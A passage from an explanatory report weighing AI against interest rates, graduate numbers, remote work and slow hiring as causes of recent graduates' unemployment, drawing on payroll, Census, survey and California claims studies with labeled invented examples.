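If the model does not let the effect of interest rates vary with an occupation's exposure, it estimates that ChatGPT's release raised unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation by about 82% relative to an unexposed one, and the estimate is highly significant. When the effect of interest rates can vary with exposure, the estimate becomes slightly negative and is no longer significant. Together, the terms for exposure after ChatGPT's release add less than 0.1 percentage points to the share of variation that the model explains.

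This result is a serious problem for comparisons of outcomes before and after November 2022, but it does not establish that interest rates caused the damage. The policy rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so high rates and widely available AI arrived almost together. Analysts may therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for AI's if they leave rates out, or mistake AI's effect for that of interest rates if they include them. Frank and colleagues do not interpret the result as causal, partly because the Federal Reserve raises rates in response to the labor market.

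In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen give a reason to doubt the interest-rate explanation. Using other economists' estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive on average. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive but has little AI exposure. Higher rates should therefore have harmed construction workers more than office workers and programmers, increasing the exposed workers' advantage. That advantage shrank instead, so the interest rate in Frank and colleagues' model may reflect something else that happened at the same time, such as the technology slump or AI.

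The Stanford researchers also split occupations at the median sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, employment of young workers fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average one. They acknowledge that the sensitivity estimates use broad occupation groups and cover workers of all ages, so young workers could respond differently. The estimates also date from 2020, before the steep rate increases of 2022, and may not reflect how those increases affected technology firms.

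Their August update reports that the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. If interest rates were the main cause, the gap should eventually have stopped growing, even though hiring can take time to recover after rates fall. Each further year of widening makes that explanation less convincing.

### When graduates began to miss out

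Frank and colleagues studied new graduates directly through the graduates' LinkedIn profiles. For each month after graduation, they compared a class's share of newly started jobs in the most AI-exposed tenth with its share of all newly started jobs. For example, if the class of 2022 took 10% of all newly started jobs but only 8% of the most exposed ones, it would be under-represented by 20% in the most exposed jobs.

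The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same path. They were over-represented in exposed jobs for the first four months, and the difference disappeared after about six months. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse. Their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release, so its initial cause must also predate ChatGPT, and it changed little when ChatGPT was released. These classes had no comparable shortfall in the least exposed jobs.

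In the same profiles, graduates from the classes of 2017 to 2022 who entered the most exposed jobs had found them 0.4 to 1.0 months sooner than classmates who entered the least exposed jobs. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, they took 0.5 to 0.6 months longer. This apparently sharp change looked like evidence that exposed jobs had become harder to get after ChatGPT's release.

The October 2026 version of the study shows that the reversal came from following recent classes for a shorter time. The researchers could observe earlier classes for up to three years, but the data ended about 19 months after the class of 2023 graduated and seven months after the class of 2024 did. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

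| | Months of searching by three graduates | Average with three years of data | Average with 19 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 2, 4, 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Less exposed jobs | 1, 3, 20 | 8 | 2 |

The shorter period leaves out the graduate who searched for 20 months, so the less exposed jobs suddenly seem much easier to find.

When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs slightly faster, by 0.11 months. The advantage was 0.11 to 0.15 months for the classes of 2017 to 2019 and larger for those of 2020 to 2022. With a six-month limit, the class of 2024 showed no significant difference. Comparing classes over equal periods also greatly reduces the extra time needed to find exposed jobs in the researchers' analysis of coursework.

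Exposed jobs lost the extra advantage they had during the pandemic and the boom, but they did not become slower to find than other jobs. However, the one-year limit excludes anyone who searched for more than a year.

### Comparisons within the same firm

The Stanford researchers control for many of the causes that affected technology employers by comparing young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month. If a firm freezes all hiring because it has too many staff or cannot borrow cheaply, the freeze affects both groups, so it does not appear as a difference between them.

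With these controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024, not in late 2022 or 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. The later decline grew to about 16% by October 2025. A 2024 start is later than the popular account of ChatGPT suggests, but it is consistent with firms needing time to adopt AI and learn to use it.

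The controls do not remove shocks that affect one department of a firm more than another. Section 174 raised the cost of developers but not of sales staff, and a company may have overhired engineers but not accountants. Either could look like an effect of AI exposure within the firm. The tax rule cannot easily explain why the broader gap kept widening after July 2025, when firms could again deduct developers' pay immediately.

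In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added that after they improved their data, the estimates with firm controls still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the analysis. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends predates the widespread use of AI. The year 2024 is therefore the best available estimate, though an uncertain one, of when a separate effect on exposed jobs appeared.

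### An early start and a later cause

Frank and colleagues argue that if AI were responsible, unemployment risk in exposed occupations should have kept rising after ChatGPT's release, as more firms adopted the technology. Instead it leveled off. This is good evidence against a sudden effect in late 2022. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because AI's effect could grow while the effects of other causes fade. These invented unemployment rates show how:

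| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Added by the technology slump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Added by AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Published rate | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Unemployment rises before AI has any effect and then stays at 5%, even though AI causes three-quarters of the excess by 2025. Someone who looked only at the published rate might wrongly conclude that AI played no part. But the rate would look the same if AI had no effect and the slump lasted. Timing can show that another cause came first, but not how much each cause contributes later.

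Unemployment among recent computing graduates rose by about two percentage points between 2022 and 2023, when job postings were falling, interest rates were rising and small firms were receiving their first tax bills under the new rule. The within-firm comparisons show no significant effect of AI exposure until the following year. The technology slump is therefore a better explanation than AI for the 2023 figures in the viral chart that started the debate, though AI may have contributed to the high rates in the 2024 table.

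## Graduate numbers, remote work and slow hiring

Technology firms cut back just as universities were producing more computing graduates than ever. According to NCES, the federal education statistics agency, bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences rose from 59,586 in 2014–15 to 104,874 in 2020–21, an increase of 76%, or almost 10% a year. Master's degrees rose by 72% over the same period, to 54,174, and many of those graduates compete for the same jobs. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from colleges, counts 112,720 people who earned a computing bachelor's degree in 2022–23, more than twice its figure for 2013–14. These totals leave out computer engineering, so they don't show whether that major grew as fast.

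The government's survey of job openings does not separate entry-level jobs from others, so advertised software jobs serve as a rough substitute. Indeed's index of software postings was 72.1 in May 2026, with February 2020 as 100. If the number of graduates has stayed at 112,720 since 2023, it is 16% higher than the 97,054 of 2019–20. Postings per new graduate would then be about 62% of their pre-pandemic level (72.1 ÷ 1.16). Most of that fall comes from the drop in postings.

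Postings include senior jobs, so the fall for beginners could be larger or smaller. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a London School of Economics working paper, uses online résumés to count new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Entry-level hires in 2023 to 2025 were 14% to 29% below their pre-pandemic average, depending on the country, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above it. These figures cover all occupations, not only computing.

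Growth in the number of graduates leads to unemployment only when job openings stop growing. The number of computing degrees grew by 8% to 11% every year from 2014–15 to 2020–21, yet unemployment among recent computing graduates was below 4% in 2022 because employers were expanding and hired the extra graduates.

### A shortage of jobs without automation

Suppose a field has 10,000 new graduates and 10,000 openings for them, and the number of graduates then grows by 5% a year while openings stay flat.

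| Year | Openings | Graduates | Without a matching job | Share of the class | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 500 | 5% | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 11,025 | 1,025 | 9% | 1,525 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 11,576 | 1,576 | 14% | 3,101 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 12,155 | 2,155 | 18% | 5,256 |

By the fourth year, 18% of the newest class has no matching job, and 5,256 graduates have failed to get one since the start, although no work has been automated. If earlier graduates compete for later openings, the total stays the same, but different people are left without a matching job.

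The effect on unemployment depends on how many of those who missed out are still looking for work. The table by major covers about six classes, or 65,256 people in this example if the class before year 0 also had 10,000. If one in five of those who missed out is still looking and the others have taken different jobs, the unemployment rate is 1.6 percentage points higher. If all of them are still looking, it is 8.1 points higher.

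EIG found that unemployment in computing rose about two points in a single year, faster than in the example. But real computing classes had been growing about twice as fast as those in the example, and openings were falling. Class size is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the 2023 figures, though it would not have had this effect without the slump in demand.

### Why students respond late

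A student who chooses a major because of today's job market enters that market about four years later. Strong demand attracts large classes, which may graduate after demand has weakened. Their difficulties then discourage new students, and the resulting small class may graduate when employers are short of people. Economists know this pattern from older research on engineers. They call it the cobweb cycle because pay and graduate numbers trace a web-like path on a supply-and-demand chart.

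NCES's degree counts have been through two such cycles since the 1980s:

| Academic year | Computing bachelor's degrees | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 (peak) | 42,337 | |
| 1995–96 (low) | 24,506 | −42% |
| 2003–04 (peak) | 59,488 | +143% |
| 2008–09 (low) | 37,992 | −36% |
| 2014–15 | 59,586 | +57% |
| 2020–21 | 104,874 | +76% |

The dot-com boom ended in 2000, but the number of degrees rose by another 57% between 1999–2000 and 2003–04, as students who had enrolled during the boom graduated. The number then fell for five years and did not regain its 2004 level until 2015. Generative AI did not contribute to either bust.

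Pierfrancesco Mei, a Goldman Sachs economist whom Lichtenberg quotes, says students usually take a few years to adjust because they need to see how earlier graduates fare and cannot easily reverse choices they made early in college. Mei thinks students may adjust faster this time because AI is so prominent. In a survey that Goldman cites, about 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major because of AI.

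### Falling enrollment

The next graduating classes are already in college, and they are smaller. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Undergraduate programs lost 18% of their students over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). These figures imply that undergraduate enrollment fell by about 6% in the first year and 12% in the second.

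The estimates could still change. Palmer and Knott (2026) note in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that only about 46% of institutions had submitted data, and the final figures are due in January. But a fall of this size is unlikely to disappear, because the Clearinghouse also found declines in fall 2025 and spring 2026.

Individual universities have seen sharper reversals. MarketWatch (2026) reports that undergraduate computer science enrollment at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class. If Carleton is typical of colleges where students choose a major in their second year, computer science graduating classes could shrink noticeably by 2028, before this fall's first-year students graduate.

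Changes in class size can distort the unemployment rate in both directions. In this invented case, AI removes five of the original 100 openings every year, while classes first grow because of an earlier boom and then shrink:

| Year | Openings | Graduates | Without a matching job | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 110 | 15 | 14% |
| 3 | 90 | 115 | 25 | 22% |
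| 4 | 85 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 5 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| 6 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0% |

In year 2, AI has removed five openings but 15 graduates don't find a matching job, so the unemployment rate overstates AI's effect. By year 6, AI has removed a quarter of the openings, yet every graduate finds a matching job. A forecaster who watched only unemployment would conclude that AI's effect peaked in year 3 and then disappeared.

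Something similar could happen to computing graduates around 2030. Their unemployment might fall because fewer people are studying computing, even if employers keep replacing junior programmers. Students are avoiding the subject partly because of bad news about graduate jobs, so reports of high unemployment can reduce later unemployment and hide the effect of automation.

Majors that students consider safe may end up with too many graduates. Enrollment in health majors rose by 6.2% at four-year institutions this fall. If jobs for these graduates grow more slowly than their numbers, their unemployment will rise. The unemployment gap between majors with high and low AI exposure would then narrow, regardless of AI's effect on the exposed majors.

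### Remote work and beginners

The size of graduating classes affects how many people compete for entry-level jobs, and remote work could affect how many of those jobs employers offer. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais argue that beginners learn less when they work apart from their colleagues, and that employers with remote teams therefore prefer experienced workers.

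The economists used the monthly CPS to compare graduates under 29 with older graduates. They also divided jobs into those that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, and those they cannot, such as nursing or mechanical engineering. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment in the remote-capable jobs rose by 0.88 percentage points among young graduates and fell by 0.11 points among older ones. In the other jobs, the gap between young and old widened briefly in 2020 and then returned to its earlier level.

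Their estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment takes four steps:

1. The age gap in remote-capable jobs widened by 0.88 + 0.11 = 0.99 points.
2. After they subtracted the change in the age gap in other jobs and adjusted for age, occupation and year, 0.65 points remained.
3. About 61% of young graduates work in remote-capable jobs, so the effect on all young graduates is 0.65 × 0.61, or about 0.40 points.
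4. Unemployment among all young graduates rose by 0.63 points, and 0.40 is about 64% of that.

The figure has a wide margin of error. The p-value of 0.029 for the 0.65 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 1.23 points. Carrying those limits through the last two steps gives a share between 6% and 120%. The data therefore support some effect of remote work, but it could be small.

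### Evidence from one large firm

The explanation for this pattern comes from a study of software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Engineers on single-building teams received 23.9% more comments on their code than those on split teams. This advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. Engineers under 29 on single-building teams lost about 2.5 comments per program relative to those on split teams, while older engineers lost 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

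Giving feedback took time. While the offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams. So remote work made experienced staff more productive in the short run but slowed the training of beginners.

The firm's hiring changed accordingly. Less than a third of the engineers it hired while its offices were closed were under 29, compared with more than half before the closure and after the reopening. While the offices were open, people hired at headquarters were also 7 to 10 years younger than those hired for remote or satellite jobs. A recession or a hiring freeze would not easily explain that difference, because the same firm was filling both kinds of job at the same time.

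Lambert and Schindler describe the employer's decision with a formula:

- Value of a junior = (yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + departure rate + promotion rate)

The yearly surplus is what the junior produces, minus pay and the cost of supervision. Suppose this surplus is zero, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, 25% of juniors become seniors each year, and the discount and departure rates add up to 25%. The junior is then worth 25,000 ÷ 0.50, or $50,000. If remote work cuts the promotion rate to 15%, the value drops to 15,000 ÷ 0.40, or $37,500. If it also adds $5,000 a year in supervision costs, the value drops to $25,000. A firm can therefore lose much of its reason to train beginners even though nothing has replaced their work.

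### Objections to the remote-work estimate

One of two objections readers raised in comments on the economists' summary for the New York Fed, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), was that software engineers at a single retailer may not represent workers in finance, consulting or health care. The engineers' work is easy to measure and they routinely review each other's code, so the effect of distance could differ in other fields. The national data cover many occupations, but they do not show whether poor training discourages employers from hiring.

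The other objection was that experienced people like remote jobs and may be taking them from beginners. The economists replied that few people change occupation and that the share of the labor force in remote-capable occupations has barely changed. This answers the concern that mechanical engineers are becoming programmers, but is a weaker response to the possibility that experienced programmers are getting remote programming jobs instead of graduates. However, each person who changes employer also leaves a vacancy behind.

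Timing is another difficulty for the remote-work explanation. Remote work spread in 2020, but computing graduates still had low unemployment in 2022, though the hiring boom may have hidden the effect at first. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed their recruitment only once emergency arrangements became permanent. But in their data, the share of hires going to juniors began its lasting fall in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out and the technology slump was under way.

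Like other CPS estimates by occupation, the comparison of remote-capable and other jobs leaves out graduates who have never worked. It also ends in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Harrington says in Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* that AI's role could change over the next few years. The 64% estimate covers a period when employers were only starting to adopt AI, so it should not be applied to 2026.

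### Separating remote work from AI

Jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home, because they involve a lot of computer work. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and the share of job advertisements that offered remote work. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Any study that compares exposed with unexposed occupations may therefore be measuring an effect of remote work.

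Emanuel and colleagues addressed this by controlling for each occupation's AI exposure and letting its effect differ by age. Their result held. Lambert and Schindler tested it on a much larger scale, with 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from 2017 to 2025. They estimated how much the junior share of hires changed after 2022 for each one-standard-deviation increase in either kind of exposure, first separately and then together. The results are in percentage points:

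| Comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included | AI alone | AI, with remote work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| By firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When two causes overlap, an estimate for one of them absorbs part of the other's effect:

- AI's apparent effect = AI's own effect + overlap × remote work's own effect

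The first row implies an overlap of about 0.65, and −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) is about −1.33, almost exactly the estimate for AI alone. By this calculation, remote work accounts for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI. The remaining effect was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The comparison may favor remote work, however, because it measures remote work more accurately than AI exposure. Remote exposure is based on what employers offered in 2021 and 2022, while AI exposure is based on a language model's judgment of which tasks AI could speed up. When two causes overlap, more of the effect tends to be attributed to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI scores and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But the errors may not be random, since two occupations with the same score may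 have adopted AI at very different speeds.

They also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that had not. The firms that had advertised remote jobs later shifted about one percentage point further toward experienced workers. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equally good measure of which firms had adopted it.

They measure the junior share of hires, which can fall without graduate unemployment rising, and they accept that AI may have large effects that their method does not capture. Olson also points out that the Stanford payroll study still found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI after it excluded remote-friendly jobs. Remote work is a serious alternative explanation for the years up to 2024, and unlike a general slowdown, it could explain why computing graduates did worse than nurses. But neither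 study compares majors, so it is unknown how much of that gap remote work explains.

### Few hires and few layoffs

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' conditions, argues that graduates are struggling mainly because employers everywhere are hiring less. It uses the hires rate, which is the number of new hires in a month as a share of employment. The separations rate is the same measure for people who quit, lose their jobs or leave for other reasons.

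| Average for the 12 months to | Hires rate | Separations rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| March 2019 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| March 2022 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| March 2026 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Hiring is as slow as it was in 2013, when the country was still recovering from the Great Recession. Fewer people are leaving their jobs too, so unemployment among experienced workers can stay low, but low turnover doesn't help people without a job. The hires rate has fallen by about a seventh since 2019. In the earlier example, a similar fall of one-sixth in the chance of finding work lengthened the average search from 3.3 months to 4.

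Hiring has not slowed more in industries that are more exposed to AI. Between 2023 and 2026 the hires rate fell most in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do relatively little of the work, and it fell less than average in the industries that employ many young graduates. This is good evidence that something broader than AI is holding back hiring, and higher interest rates may be part of it. But the data are not broken down by age or occupation, so they would show no change if a bank stopped hiring junior programmers and hired the same number of branch staff instead.

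In a separate analysis of occupations, the Economic Policy Institute compares young people with and without degrees. On its index, where zero is the average occupation, mean AI exposure is 1.00 for young graduates' jobs and −0.61 for young non-graduates' jobs. Unemployment nevertheless rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. If AI were the main cause, it should have risen more among graduates. The comparison is limited because the two groups differ in much more than exposure, and other problems may have raised unemployment among young people without degrees. It also averages computing graduates with teachers and nurses, so it could miss a large effect on a few majors.

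A general slowdown cannot by itself explain differences between majors. If it added one point to every major's unemployment rate, the ranking would stay the same. It would do more harm in a fast-growing major, since more of that major's graduates are newcomers who need a first job. Suppose unemployment is 12% in the newest class and 3% in the five before it:

| Class size | Newest class as a share of all six | Unemployment rate |
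|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% a year | 21% | 4.9% |
| Stays the same | 17% | 4.5% |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 13% | 4.1% |

Growth adds only 0.4 points here, but the gap between computer science and all majors in the 2024 table was 2.8 points. Slow hiring is probably a large part of why graduates in general are struggling, but a small part of why computing graduates are struggling more.

None of these recent changes explains why graduates lost their advantage over the average worker. On Olson's measure, the advantage had disappeared by February 2019, when few people worked remotely and the hires rate was close to its highest level in more than a decade. Olson cites Cleveland Fed research that traces the decline in young graduates' job-finding advantage back to around 2000. In early 2026, recent graduates' unemployment rate was 1.4 percentage points above the overall rate, the widest gap on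 record. AI, remote work and slow hiring may all have widened the gap, but a forecaster shouldn't attribute all of it to any of them, because part of it reflects the earlier trend.

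## What payroll and government records show

Payroll files, government job records and the monthly labor survey all run into 2025 or 2026, well past the last year in the table by major. None lists what a worker studied, so researchers group young people by occupation, industry or age instead. They can use these sources to test whether job prospects have worsened for young workers in AI-exposed jobs and, if so, whether that has raised graduates' unemployment.

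### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of these firms, which have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the set fixed ensures that firms joining or leaving ADP aren't mistaken for changes in employment. The researchers convert job titles into occupations, rank them by the Eloundou exposure scores and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. About 30% of job titles are missing, and the researchers fill these gaps where possible with the same worker's occupation in another month.

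Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% compares the two groups:

- Young workers in exposed jobs at the start: 100
- Number if they had kept pace with the less exposed group: 100 × 1.10 = 110
- Actual number: 100 × 0.89 = 89
- Shortfall: (110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%

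Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Reading the 19% as the share of young people's exposed jobs that have disappeared overstates the fall by more than two-thirds.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures are not directly comparable because they came from a model that controls for changes at each firm.

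Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the premise that new graduates feel AI's effects first. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, who left exposed jobs no more often than before.

A general hiring slowdown could produce part of this pattern. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and a slowdown would affect that age group most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, to whom this explanation should not apply.

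Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. This link weakened with age, and there was no similar link for working with the model. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, but occupations with easily automated tasks may also differ from others in other ways.

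### What the education result means for graduates

The estimate shrinks most when the researchers account for education. Among firms tracked since 2018, young people's employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the gap to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to +1. Among firms tracked since 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

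Adjusting for education shrinks the estimated effect because exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed quintiles also means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. If AI harms educated workers by replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. If something else has hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted estimate is better.

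Neither reading gives much support to the argument from unemployment by major, because that argument compares graduates with other graduates. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and the difference between more and less exposed occupations was muted. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, the difference was clearer, with employment shrinking in the most exposed occupations and growing in the least exposed. Much of the gap is therefore between graduate and non-graduate work, or among jobs that few graduates hold.

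If AI is replacing knowledge that many degrees provide, unemployment should rise in most majors, and their ranking by unemployment rate may barely change. A general shock to educated workers would have the same effect. In both cases, a forecaster would learn more from the unemployment rate for all graduates than from the difference in rates between computer science and philosophy majors.

### Earlier trends and national surveys

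Part of the divergence predates generative AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022. By mid-2026 it was about 17 points below that level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped in late 2022. This is a good argument against the claim that only a temporary boom was ending. It is weaker against explanations based on slower changes that began earlier, such as the spread of remote work, because the decline was already under way when ChatGPT came out.

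The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. It has more large firms and more exposed occupations, and far fewer restaurants and shops. To check how much this matters, the researchers repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the ACS. The figures show how much faster or slower young people's employment grew in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, in percentage points:

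| Industries | ADP payrolls | ACS | 95% interval for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where many computing graduates look for work. They differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the ACS shows young people's exposed jobs growing much faster than other jobs. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, which explains some of the difference. If the researchers count respondents without weighting them, the overall ACS gap widens from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far short of 13.2 points.

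There is fairly strong evidence that young people's employment in AI-exposed office work weakened, but little evidence that this happened across the whole economy. Some young workers may have found similar work in the public sector or at firms outside ADP's sample.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young people's employment in highly exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In the monthly Current Population Survey, the result is −0.127, a relative decline, even though the number of young people in exposed jobs was nearly the same as before.

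Because of these weaknesses and the sensitivity of their within-firm estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description of what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect.

### Hires in government records

Government records, which aren't limited to one company's clients, show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses counts of jobs and hires by age, industry and state, drawn from records that match workers to employers. In the 20% of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, statistically adjusted employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries.

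By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered, but only because they employed fewer young people. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a quarter, a rate of 20%. If its young workforce shrinks to 880 and it hires 176 a quarter, the rate is again 20%, and a forecaster who watched only the rate would miss the 12% drop in jobs for new applicants.

Tucker finds that hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. AI is therefore a less likely cause of the first decline, because employers need time to test a new tool and reorganize work around it. A drop within months better fits the technology slump or firms acting on what they expected AI to do. However, a slump confined to technology firms would not explain why the association between AI exposure and fewer young hires appears in most sectors of the economy. Nor would it explain why hiring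 of young workers, both for new positions and to replace people who left, fell more sharply than hiring of older workers in the same industries.

Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. That would be at most about 3 percentage points of the 12% decline. Some estimates also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker considers remote work and rising education as possible explanations.

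These records group people by industry, so a bank's programmers and receptionists are counted together. They can show that young people lost jobs in exposed industries, but not whether those losses were in the jobs AI can do.

### Layoffs in California

Unemployment insurance claims record people who lose jobs, and California's are available within weeks. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes claims through May 2026. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list, and the researchers group these occupations by exposure to AI. California's own data matter because the national claims records omit the state's computer workers in most months since 2020.

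Statewide, the researchers found no statistically significant increase from before the pandemic in the most exposed occupations' share of claims. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017 to 2019.

Among people with a bachelor's degree, however, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. These months aren't directly comparable because claims normally rise in the middle of the year. But a separate analysis that compares these workers with similarly educated people in less exposed jobs also found a lasting increase. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by over 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the average exposure of claimants had started to climb several months before ChatGPT's release.

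The 2023 peak and the early start in the Bay Area both point to the technology slump as a cause. Hyman and colleagues agree that the slump explains the initial rise but think it explains less of what continued into 2026. To check whether claims data can detect AI-related layoffs, they looked at six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from those firms' workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and an estimated 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The test confirms that claims data capture mass layoffs quickly, but it cannot show whether AI caused these layoffs.

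Claims from exposed occupations did not rise disproportionately among the young. Hyman and colleagues are not surprised, because young people are less likely to claim benefits. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the payroll studies. But if AI is causing the claims by college-educated workers, some established employees have been losing their jobs while graduates have been failing to find work. Graduate unemployment would then give little advance warning of wider layoffs.

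### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu ask whether unemployment among recent graduates has risen. They use CPS data through August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree but no higher degree and are not enrolled in school. This group is younger than the New York Fed's and closer to the people the popular argument is about. They chose 2026 because they think it may be the first year in which enough firms used AI to affect a graduating class.

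They compare summers only with other summers. In June, July and August, unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, because a whole class starts looking for work at once. Comparing this summer with last spring would show a jump of about that size even in a normal year.

The rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It rose in June and then started to fall, as it usually does.

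Fairlie and Wu's wider measure of unemployment, which adds the "sidelined unemployed" (graduates who want a job but are not searching), did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Some of these graduates may be moving or may not have started to look yet. There is therefore no large increase in unemployment hidden among discouraged graduates who still want work.

A steady rate could hide damage if the job market was improving for everyone else. The researchers therefore compared recent graduates with two other groups, using difference-in-differences:

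- Graduates aged 30 to 49 have the same level of education but are rarely looking for a first job. If AI hurts beginners, recent graduates should fall behind them.
- Young people without a degree are the same age but usually work in less exposed jobs. If AI hurts graduate work, recent graduates should fall behind them too.

Recent graduates did not fall significantly behind either experienced graduates or young people without degrees. The comparison with experienced graduates understates AI's effect if they are also losing jobs to AI, as the California claims might suggest. The comparison with young non-graduates understates it if AI hurts them too, and the payroll data show declines in exposed jobs that few graduates hold. However, Waldron found that labor force participation fell among young non-graduates. That should make recent graduates look worse by comparison, yet Fairlie and Wu found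 no significant deterioration.

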